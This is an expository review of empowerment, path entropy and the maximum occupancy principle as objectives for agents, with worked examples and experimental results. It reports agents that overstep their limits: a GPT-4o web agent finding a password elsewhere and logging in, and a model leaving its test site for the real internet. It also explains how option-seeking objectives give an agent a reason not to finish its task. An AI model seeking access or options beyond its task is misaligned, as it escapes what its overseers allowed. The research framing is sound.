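# Agents that value options for their own sake, and how they depart from their designers' goals

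## What it means to value options rather than outcomes

An option-based objective scores a situation by how many futures remain open from it, or by how varied those futures are, while an outcome-based objective scores what actually happens. Over the past two decades, artificial intelligence researchers have proposed several option-based objectives for agents, which are robots or programs that sense their surroundings and act on them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce one of these by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is better to own one, even with no bottle to open, and they would decide this without comparing how the rest of their lives would go with and without it. Salge and colleagues ask the same question about being rich or poor, healthy or sick, and free or imprisoned, and suggest that the common element is preparedness.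 Other things being equal, people prefer states in which their actions can make a large difference.

Someone who wants a corkscrew to open the wine on the table values it for an outcome, and loses interest if the bottle turns out to have a screw cap. If they have no wine but still want the corkscrew, they value it for an option, a future action or outcome that is still open. This example does not show that people want options for their own sake. A teetotaller might not care about the corkscrew, and Salge and colleagues treat preparedness as a stand-in for an organism's prospects of survival and reproduction. The stand-in appeals to designers of machines because an agent could compute it without knowing which opportunities, if any, will arise.

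Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback), had already proposed a similar idea as a maxim. *On Constructing a Reality* (1973) ends with his Ethical Imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He seems to have meant only some kinds of choice. Pangaro, in *Invitation to Recursioning*, recalls that von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggested many arbitrary variations. Von Foerster wanted viable alternatives, each a path to effective action given our goals, whereas the formal objectives count options without regard to goals. He also meant the imperative as a rule for himself, not as a command to others. In a lecture to family therapists, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), he traced ethics to "I shall" and moral codes to "Thou shalt". Dodig-Crnkovic, in *The Relation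 between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative*, adds that maximising future states doesn't settle which of the many choices are good, and that von Foerster looked to dialogue with other people for the criteria.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the work on these objectives uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. Its *state* is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, such as the room it is in, its battery charge and whether it holds a parcel. An *action* is a choice it can make at one time step, such as moving north. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might make the robot turn left nine times in ten when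 it is in the corridor with a parcel. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action. The designers might set the reward to 1 when a parcel reaches the right desk and 0 otherwise.

Because rewards arrive at different times, a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the standard definition of the value of a state s under a policy, which is the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come:

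V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

If γ = 0.9 and a robot is certain to deliver its parcel on the third step and earn nothing else, its current state has a value of 0.81. The *value function* assigns a value to every state, and the optimal value function assigns the value that the best possible policy would achieve from that state.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these pieces. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) lists its five parts: the states, the actions, the rewards, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the robot is standing at a locked door, what happens next doesn't depend on the route it took to get there. An *absorbing state* is one that the agent cannot leave, such as the bottom of a stairwell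 if the robot falls down it and nobody fetches it. Sutton and colleagues also represent the successful end of a task as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of zero. An objective that counts open futures therefore gives a low score to both the wrecked robot and the one that has finished for good.

An ordinary value function scores a state by the future reward expected from it. A robot holding the parcel beside the right desk is in a better state than one in the basement, although neither has received any reward yet. The difference comes entirely from the reward for delivery, so it disappears if the designers set that reward to zero. An option-based objective scores states directly by the options available from them, without using a reward for delivery.

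The word "option" had an earlier technical meaning in reinforcement learning. Sutton and colleagues define an option as a course of action that may last for many steps, made up of a policy, a condition for starting and a condition for stopping. One of their examples is opening a door. The robot can start only where there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. They chose the word as a generalisation of "action", to cover both single movements and long routines. An option in this sense is part of the agent's repertoire. In the literature on option-based objectives, options are the possibilities that the agent's situation leaves open, so saying that an agent has many options describes its situation rather than the routines it has learned. A robot in a bricked-up storeroom still has its door-opening routine in memory, but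 it has nowhere to go. The two senses are connected in a line of work that Klissarov and colleagues survey, in which an agent discovers new multi-step routines by searching for ones that lead to distinguishable end states.

### Measuring uncertainty and influence

Counting futures is easy when every action has one sure result. When chance plays a part, researchers turn to information theory, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, set out the three quantities that they need. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a variable X is:

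H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. If the parcel robot is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, the entropy of its location is 2 bits. If it is certain to be in the mail room, the entropy is 0.

*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose the robot picks one of four doors at random, goes through, and reads the room number on the far side. If each door leads to a different room, the number identifies the door, and the mutual information between door and number is 2 bits. If all four doors lead to the same room, the mutual information is 0, no matter how varied the robot's choices are.

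*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input could produce:

C = max I(X; Y), over all probability distributions p(x)

Now suppose two of the four doors open into the same room. A robot that picks doors evenly gets 1.5 bits, because the shared room comes up half the time. If it adjusts its choices so that the three rooms come up equally often, it gets log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the most it can get. This maximum is the capacity. It depends on the doors and the room numbers, and stays the same whatever the robot does, even if it never moves.

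Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses. Other proposals, such as the maximum occupancy principle, are based on the entropy of the agent's future actions and states.

### Seeking options and seeking knowledge

A *task reward*, also called an extrinsic reward, is one that the designers define for progress on a task, such as delivering a parcel. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent computes from its own situation, knowledge or behaviour. The idea comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is satisfying in itself rather than for a separate result. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives and sorts them into three families. Curiosity objectives reward prediction error, uncertainty or progress in learning. Entropy objectives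 reward reaching states that the agent has rarely visited. Competency objectives, which include empowerment, reward the ability to bring about reliably distinguishable results.

Option-seeking and curiosity are easy to confuse because both can lead a robot through an unopened door. Once a curious robot can predict every room and lock in a building, it has nothing left to gain there, but an option-seeking robot still prefers a hallway with six doors to a broom cupboard. An option-seeking robot can also be content in a place it hardly knows. Salge and colleagues write that high empowerment is satisfactory even if little is known about the environment. Their 2014 paper describes the contrast as a change of question, from what would be a good thing to do to what would be a good state to be in.

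Information gain and empowerment also diverge in people. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) tracked both while adults and children explored an open-ended game. It reported that the information players gained in each episode fell as they used up the most accessible observations, while their empowerment kept rising at a steady rate. Nobody had asked the players to maximise either one, so the result doesn't show which of them, if either, motivated the play.

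In an artificial agent, the drives for empowerment and information gain can support each other. To compute its empowerment, an agent needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) notes that the agent improves this model by pursuing information gain, which means reducing the model's uncertainty. For example, a robot that has never tried a door cannot properly judge how much that door adds to its options.

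### Why designers want such objectives

The main attraction of valuing options is that designers don't have to specify a task. Salge and colleagues hope for artificial agents that can decide what to do in any situation, and they want one formula that works for different kinds of agent. The same calculation would cover money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. A robot that lost a wheel or gained a camera would keep the same objective and need only a new estimate of what it can do.

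*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) describes task rewards as expensive, slow to write and prone to human error, especially for complex tasks. Even a correct reward may be too sparse to learn from. A robot that earns 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise learns nothing from a thousand attempts in which it never finds the desk, whereas an intrinsic reward gives it something to improve at every step.

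Researchers also hope that experience gathered without a task will help with many tasks later. Keller and colleagues tested this by letting agents explore on intrinsic reward alone, then measuring how well the resulting world models supported tasks the agents had not practised. On 25 simulated movement problems with joint readings as input, many of the intrinsic objectives did as well as training on the task reward. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agents saw only as images, the best objective reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task reward, and many competency methods did no better than random exploration. Curiosity did best overall. Keller and colleagues suspect that mutual information is hard to estimate from images. If so, the poor results are partly due to the estimates rather than the aim of having options, but a designer would still have to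 rely on those estimates.

### The missing goal

The *intended goal* is what the designers or users want the agent to bring about, but the agent works from a *proxy objective*, the one it actually receives or learns. Any proxy can fail. A robot that earns a reward of 1 per delivery might repeatedly carry the same parcel in and out. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores higher on the proxy while doing worse on the intended goal. A reward for deliveries still refers to parcels and desks, whereas the formulas for option-based objectives contain actions, states and probabilities but no term for the intended goal.

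Whether an option-seeking agent serves the intended goal therefore depends on the environment. A walking robot can do more on its feet than on its back, so a preference for keeping its options open will tend to keep it upright, as its designers intend. But a delivery robot can take a parcel to any desk in the building only while it still holds the parcel, so the same preference gives it a reason not to complete the delivery.

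Matusch and colleagues offer some evidence of how closely empowerment agrees with task reward. They calculated both for seven agents in each of three Atari games and five agents in Minecraft, and across these 26 pairings of agent and game the correlation was 0.41. In Montezuma's Revenge, which demands long-term planning, two of the agents had high empowerment but a low score. Task reward is itself only a proxy, and empowerment correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with a measure of similarity to human players.

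Matusch and colleagues measured whether agents "use many options" from one step to the next, not whether they "have many options", which is what Salge and colleagues want an agent to maximise. None of the 26 agents was trying to raise its empowerment. An agent that did try would seek out the states where empowerment is highest, including any that the recorded agents never reached, so a correlation among agents pursuing other things is a weak guide to what it would find there.

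## Empowerment as a measure of an agent's options

Good players of the board game Othello keep many legal moves open, even before they know which ones they will need. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated this habit as one case of a general rule, and gave the rule a mathematical form that they called empowerment. They imagine an agent that is free to carry out any sequence of n actions, and ask how much information it could pass to its own sensors through its choice of sequence. The n-step empowerment of a state r is

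E(r) = max I(Aⁿ; S | r), over all probability distributions p(aⁿ)

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of actions and S is the agent's sensor reading just after the last action. The formula is the channel capacity defined earlier, with action sequences as input and sensor readings as output.

### Counting results, with and without noise

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable results. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an endless square grid. It can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it senses its own position. In one step it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many of them end in the same cell (moving left then right ends where staying put twice does), so the agent can reach only 13 cells and its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In general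 it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps.

Walls reduce the number of cells an agent can reach. In the corner of a room, two of the four moves fail and leave the agent where it was, so one step has three possible results and the empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In two steps, the agent can end up in any of six cells, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits.

Noise lowers empowerment, even when the agent can bring about as many results. Suppose a robot has two buttons, one for a red light and one for a green light, and a loose wire swaps their effects 10% of the time. Without the fault, its empowerment would be 1 bit. With the fault, knowing which button was pressed still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour, which is the entropy of a 90/10 chance. The robot's empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, reached when it presses the buttons equally often. If the wire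 swaps the effects half the time, the empowerment is zero, although both colours still appear as often as before.

Other agents can be a source of noise. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot accurately predict. Simulated agents that maximised empowerment therefore avoided collisions without an explicit rule to do so.

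The maximum in the formula matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect and one a different effect. If the agent chose all 100 equally often, it would take the odd action 1% of the time, and the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits. Giving the odd action half the probability raises it to 1 bit, the correct value for an agent with two distinct choices.

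### Scoring a state and acting in it

The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are hypothetical. Choosing evenly among five actions on the open grid would give an agent its 2.32 bits, but an agent that maximises empowerment does not move at random. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the formula to a person working alongside a robot, describes the maximising distribution as "a device for scoring the state" and not a model of what the person will do.

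Designers need a second rule to turn these scores into behaviour. Usually the agent considers each available action, averages the empowerment of the states that might follow, and takes the action with the highest average. Once it reaches the spot in a room with the highest empowerment, it can stop there, whereas an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle keeps varying its actions.

Salge and colleagues found an odd effect of measuring empowerment in their 2014 paper, using a simulated world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. One of their agents could dig but not climb. Digging down would have trapped it, so it usually stayed on the surface. The cells below still counted towards its score because it could have dug to them. Its position was therefore rated highly partly because of options that, if used, would have removed most of its others. A variant called sustainable empowerment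 avoids this by counting only states from which the agent could return.

Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and doesn't adjust it in response to what it observes. Suppose the robot's wires are crossed half the time, but a warning lamp shows, after a one-step wait, whether they are crossed. A two-step plan fixed in advance gives the robot no control over the colour, and so 0 bits of empowerment, but if the robot can check the lamp before acting, it can produce whichever colour it chooses and has 1 bit. *Goal Revelation* uses this closed-loop form, in which later actions may depend on what the agent has seen. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation.

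### Finding the maximum

With noise, counting results is not enough, and the standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It treats each sequence as a single action and works as follows:

1. Give every action a the same probability p(a).
2. Work out the overall probability p(s) of each result s.
3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], which measures how far its results stand out from the average.
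4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate of empowerment, Σ p(a) d(a), stops changing.

The earlier robot has four doors, two of which open into the same room. Each door starts with a probability of 1/4, so the shared room has a probability of 1/2 and the other two rooms have 1/4 each. The doors to the separate rooms have d = 2 and the doors to the shared room have d = 1, which gives a first estimate of 1.5 bits. Step 4 multiplies the probabilities of the doors to the separate rooms by 4 and those of the doors to the shared room by 2. After rescaling, the doors to the separate rooms have a probability of 1/3 each and the doors to the shared room 1/6 each. All three rooms are now equally likely, and the estimate settles at the capacity of 1.58 bits. Noisy problems usually take many more rounds.

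The difficulty is the number of sequences. Five actions make 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten.

### Horizon, sensors and strength

An agent's ranking of states depends on how far ahead it looks. At one step, the centre of a locked three-by-three room scores 2.32 bits, the same as open ground. At two steps, the agent can reach nine cells in the room, which gives 3.17 bits, compared with 3.70 outside. Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment in a 100-cell maze at several horizons and found that at ten steps, cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze.

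Looking further ahead can make empowerment less useful. If an agent looks far enough ahead to reach every cell from every other cell, all 100 cells score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and it has no reason to prefer any of them. The scores also become equal if the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, because every sequence then counts as a different result. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the all-powerful, all-knowing gods who had to act through limited human fighters at Troy. The method needs limits on sensing and acting, and how to choose suitable ones was still a research question when they wrote.

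The choice of sensors can change how positions rank by empowerment, even when the world stays the same. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the endless grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. Far from the box, the agent has 5.93 bits. If the box is fixed, it blocks some routes, and empowerment near it falls as low as 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent can sense the box. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment near the box rises as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits in every cell. A designer who adds a sensor for a pushable box therefore gives the agent a reason to go to it, even if the objective doesn't mention boxes.

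In worlds with continuous movement, an agent's empowerment also depends on its strength. Salge and colleagues calculated the empowerment of a pendulum under different limits on its motor's power. With a weak motor, empowerment was high when the pendulum was upright and low when it hung down. With a stronger motor, a new peak appeared around the hanging position, and the pendulum could stay there. They explain that a pendulum with a strong motor can reach all the relevant positions from the bottom, so it gains little by balancing at the top.

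### What empowerment-maximising agents do

With moderate horizons, agents tend to behave in ways that look sensible. On a grid they leave corners and walls for the middle of rooms, and in a maze they head for central places. Jung and colleagues showed that an empowerment-driven controller could swing a pendulum up, over several swings if necessary, and hold it upright. Near the top, small pushes lead to very different later positions. The method also worked on a simulated bicycle and on a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint.

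These agents also avoid death without any penalty for dying. Klyubin and colleagues note that if a predator eats the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues tested this in their block world by placing an agent on the smaller side of a stream of deadly lava. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, laid it over the stream and crossed to the larger side, and it never touched the lava. It scored states by sampling sequences of 15 steps, but chose its actions by comparing only the states one step away. Picking up the block, carrying it and laying it down each seem to have raised the score of the agent's state a little, so it didn't need to plan a bridge.

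The agent knew exactly how lava behaves, and the lava was within its horizon. Salge and colleagues point out that a cliff just beyond the horizon does not affect empowerment. In the maze, local empowerment scores agree with the wider layout, but nobody had worked out in general when to expect this agreement. Salge and colleagues describe a follow-up to the box experiment in which the agreement broke down where the agent was too far from the box to reach it within its horizon.

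### Three hypotheses

Salge and colleagues' 2013 survey sets out three claims behind this research. One, the behavioural hypothesis, is that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. The survey argues that death provides too little feedback for evolution to prepare an animal for every situation, so a general sense of which situations are good would help. It does not make the stronger claim that living things actually calculate their empowerment.

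The evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation tends to change organisms' bodies in ways that raise their empowerment. Sensors use energy, so a species should lose those that give it no information about the effects of its actions. Klyubin and colleagues, in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), give the example of eyes in a place with no light. They also simulated evolution, and agents near a signal source evolved sensor layouts that raised their empowerment. In later versions of this work, agents close to the source evolved sensors that located it in two dimensions, while those far away evolved sensors that detected only its direction.

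These simulations selected for empowerment directly, so they show what such selection would produce, not whether natural selection selects for it. Salge and colleagues propose a better test: evolve agents for some other objective and see whether their empowerment rises anyway. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) write cautiously that various scenarios suggest empowerment "could identify the preferred direction" of evolution or adaptation.

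The third hypothesis, about artificial intelligence, is that empowerment gives machines a motivation that needs no task and still produces behaviour useful for many goals. The pendulum and the lava bridge support it, though people tend to choose test problems where the desired state leaves many options open. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment maximiser won't seek out a goal state with low empowerment, and they call how to add such goals "fully open". They also say that the research is not conclusive for any of the three hypotheses, and that all three may be worded too generally to test by experiment until someone applies them to a particular case.

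### Estimating empowerment at scale

Empowerment can't be calculated exactly for most realistic agents. The block-world agent had twelve actions and looked 15 steps ahead, so it had about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. Salge and colleagues sampled 1,000 of them at a time and counted the different places where they ended. Sampling undercounts places that only a few sequences reach, so the agent favours options it can reach in several ways.

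When actions are continuous, a perfect sensor could record them to unlimited precision, which would make empowerment infinite, so designers have to assume some noise and some limit on the agent's strength. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as too slow for a robot that must act in real time. One faster method treats the effects of actions as approximately linear, with bell-curve noise, because engineers already know how to calculate the capacity of such a channel. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses this method, with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

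Neural networks offered another route. In 2015 Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende proposed estimating empowerment with a variational bound, a quantity that is easier to compute and cannot exceed the true value. One common form trains a network q to guess the agent's actions from the state where it began and the result it reached:

I(A; S | r) ≥ H(A | r) + E[log₂ q(A | S, r)]

The right-hand side is close to the true mutual information if the network predicts well, and adjusting the action probabilities can then raise it towards the capacity. If the network predicts badly, the agent seems to have fewer options than it does. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) still described true empowerment as an ideal that researchers can often only approximate.

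### Language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) applied the measure to agents that read a text description of their situation and write their next action. They wanted to gauge such agents' general capability without designing tasks and scoring rules for each ability.

Their measure, effective empowerment, drops the maximum. It is the mutual information between the action the agent actually takes and a state some random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visits. Like Matusch and colleagues' measure, it therefore measures how an agent uses its options rather than how many it has. An agent that always took the same action in the same state would score zero, however capable it was. Song and colleagues gave their agents many goals to draw out varied behaviour, but their estimator uses neither the goals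 nor the rewards.

Empowerment is harder to estimate from text because the same state can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues train two scoring networks on recordings of the agents. The first learns to match a current description with a later one from the same run, rather than with descriptions from other runs. The second does the same but is also given the action the agent took. The average difference between their scores estimates how much information the action gives about the future.

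They first checked the method on two puzzles small enough to calculate empowerment directly, which were a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves disks between rods. Across states, the rank correlation between estimated and directly calculated empowerment was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order. When they reworded the grid descriptions at random, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting. The Tower of Hanoi was harder, and in one comparison with reworded descriptions, the average estimate was 0.025 bits when the true figure was 0.295.

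In both puzzles, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. Without instructions to reason step by step, the agents' effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

Song and colleagues then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out everyday tasks. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with task reward. On the shopping site the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 pairs of model and site the correlation was only 0.39, but none of the five simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited, exceeded 0.16.

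The measure also jumped when an agent gained access. In a version of a shop's administration site that required a login, GPT-4o with a short memory found the password on another page and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. Song and colleagues suggest that monitors could use such jumps to spot an agent gaining control that nobody had thought to list in advance.

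Their case for reading empowerment as capability rests on a result adapted from earlier work by Vivek Myers and colleagues. For an agent that looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where E is effective empowerment, β measures how closely the agent's choices follow reward, e is Euler's number (about 2.72), and J is the agent's average discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. High empowerment thus puts a floor under J. But J is an average over all possible rewards, and the result assumes that these are uniformly distributed over states, so that no state is more likely than another to be valuable. On a shopping site, an error page would be as likely to be the goal as a completed order.

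Some of the failures that Song and colleagues report occurred on tasks that don't fit this assumption. On WebArena's imitation of the discussion site Reddit, one model left the test site for the real internet in about 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, empowerment rose with model size and reward in the airline tasks, but the order reversed in the retail tasks, where all three models passed only 3% to 7% of the time. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the estimator counted as influence over the future.

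## Variety of future paths as an objective

An agent can have high empowerment while standing still, because empowerment measures what the agent's actions could achieve. Path entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's future actions and states will be, summed over time. An agent that maximises the entropy of its actions therefore has to keep varying what it does.

### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more ways to be coiled than to be straight. Physicists call this kind of push, towards states with more possible arrangements, an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a version that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures. They define the path entropy of a state x over a time τ as

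S(x, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x) d(path)

The integral covers every path the system might take from x in that time, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. The force is

F(x, τ) = T ∇S(x, τ)

Here ∇S points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the push.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems under this force. A particle in a box moved to the centre, the farthest point from the walls. A cart swung its hanging pole up and kept it upright, where the pole could easily reach any other angle. The other two systems imitated tests of animal intelligence. In the tool-use test, a large disc stood for the animal, and an object lay in a tube too narrow for the disc to enter. The large disc knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed the object. In the cooperation test, two discs in separate compartments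 pushed down on both ends of a string together, pulling an object within reach of both. The discs did this without being given these goals, because path entropy covered every moving part of the system, and an object that could move freely allowed more paths than one that was stuck.

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that the force might provide a general physical model of adaptive behaviour. Kappen (2013) replied in *Comment* that their formula could not explain the particle or the pole. In a system of this kind, path entropy is the sum of the uncertainty that random jolts add at each time step. If the jolts are equally strong everywhere, as Kappen says they were in these simulations, each step adds the same uncertainty wherever the system is. Every starting point then has the same path entropy, so the force is zero. Walls make no difference if the particle bounces off them elastically, because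 a bounce only mirrors the path.

Kappen allowed that the formula might still work for the tool and string puzzles if parts of those systems were hidden, but noted that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not mentioned this condition. He disputed whether path entropy explained the simulated objects' behaviour, not the behaviour itself. *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces* (Canessa, 2013) called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true", and proposed a force derived from a different thermodynamic model.

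### The maximum occupancy principle

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) applies path entropy to an agent that chooses its own actions. Its maximum occupancy principle (MOP) is the proposal that agents try to occupy as much of the space of possible paths as they can. Under this principle, food and other rewards matter only because they let the agent keep moving.

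Along a single path, the agent's return is

R = −Σ γᵗ [α ln π(aₜ|sₜ) + β ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)]

The agent earns more when it takes an action that its policy π makes unlikely, and more again when that action has an unlikely result. The weights α and β set how much each kind of surprise counts, and γ is the discount factor. Averaging over all the paths that might follow from a state gives the state's value:

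V(s) = E{Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]}

H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen. In a world without chance, the second term is zero. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The value of a state can also be split into what the agent earns at this step and what it can expect afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a Bellman equation:

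V(s) = α H(A|s) + Σ π(a|s) [β H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

Let Q(s, a) stand for the part in square brackets when the agent behaves as well as possible from the next step on. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the best policy and the value it achieves are

π*(a|s) = exp[Q(s, a)/α] / Σ exp[Q(s, b)/α]

V*(s) = α ln Σ exp[Q(s, a)/α]

where the sums cover all the actions available in s. Every available action keeps some probability, and those with better futures get more. Only the ratio of β to α affects the policy. To find the values, the agent can start by giving every state a value of zero and apply the last formula repeatedly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges to the same unique solution, whatever the starting values.

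Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, and an agent will stay forever in a room that always offers nine actions. Its best policy is to choose among them with equal probability, which yields ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats per step and a discounted total of ln 9 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 21.97 nats. In a room that always offers four actions, the total is ln 4 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.86 nats. An agent standing between the two rooms, with one action leading to each, would choose the nine-action room with odds of about 1,480 to 1, since exp[0.9 × (21.97 − 13.86)] ≈ 1,480.

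Death is an absorbing state in which the only action is to stay, so its value is zero. If the same agent had to choose between the nine-action room and death, it would choose death about once in 390 million choices. The successful end of a task also has a value of zero if it is modelled as an absorbing state.

The agent's preferences among states depend on such differences. With β = 0, if every state offered nine actions and none were absorbing, each state would be worth 22.0 nats and the best policy would be to wander at random. Kappen similarly objects to causal entropic forces that path entropy gives no reason to go anywhere in particular when every place adds the same amount of uncertainty.

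### Why entropy, and which entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only suitable measure of how much path space an agent occupies. They assume that the gain from a step depends only on its probability p, that rarer steps bring larger gains, and that the gain changes smoothly with p. They also require the expected gain from a two-step path to equal the sum of the expected gains from its two steps. Probabilities multiply along a path, so the gains add up only if they are logarithms. For example, two steps with probability 1/2 each make a path with probability 1/4, and ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4. The only function that meets these conditions is −k ln p, where k is a positive constant, and its average is entropy.

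The theorem provides a way to measure occupancy but no reason for an agent to want it. It also treats an action and its result as one step, which gives them equal weight. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues generalise this by weighting actions and results separately, with α and β. Most of their experiments use β = 0, so the agent gets no reward for unpredictable results.

Many reinforcement learning methods that add an entropy bonus to a task reward use relative entropy, which compares the agent's policy with a default one. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, the agent earns

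H(A|s) − ln |A(s)|

at each step, where |A(s)| is the number of actions available. Choosing evenly among nine actions then earns ln 9 − ln 9 = 0. Choosing among four also earns zero, and so does being dead, with one action. Zero is the most the agent can earn, so it has no reason to prefer any of these states. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave this objective to an agent that needed food, it wandered at random and soon died. The preference returns if the default policy has nine actions everywhere, even in death, because the agent then loses the same ln 9 at every step and a dead agent scores −ln 9 for ever. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find it hard to justify a default policy that includes actions the agent cannot take.

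A weakness of absolute entropy is that the score depends on how the designer lists the actions. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Its empowerment is only 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. In such a state, a MOP agent with α = 1 and β = 0 could earn ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats at every step by choosing evenly among the 100 actions, even though about 99% of its choices would have the same effect.

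### What the agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared MOP agents with agents rewarded for staying alive. Neither kind had a designer's task to fail at, so the experiments show what MOP agents prefer but don't show that they are misaligned. To keep the survival agents from being too predictable, the researchers made them act at random some of the time, usually just often enough that both kinds of agent lived equally long.

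One world had four connected rooms of 25 cells each, with food in a corner of every room. An agent could stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, with fewer choices beside a wall. It used one unit of energy per step and died when it ran out. The MOP agent visited all four rooms, and reached every cell unless the food gave very little energy. The survival agent, which also got a tiny reward for reaching food, spent most of its time near one food source, even though 45% of its actions were random. A third agent, which moved entirely at random, starved before it had explored much of the world.

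The MOP agent could also act predictably, heading for food with little or no variation when its energy was low. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues changed how much energy it could store, it ate often with a small store and could ignore the food most of the time with a large one. A designer who wanted the agent to eat would therefore get that behaviour only while low energy threatened its other options.

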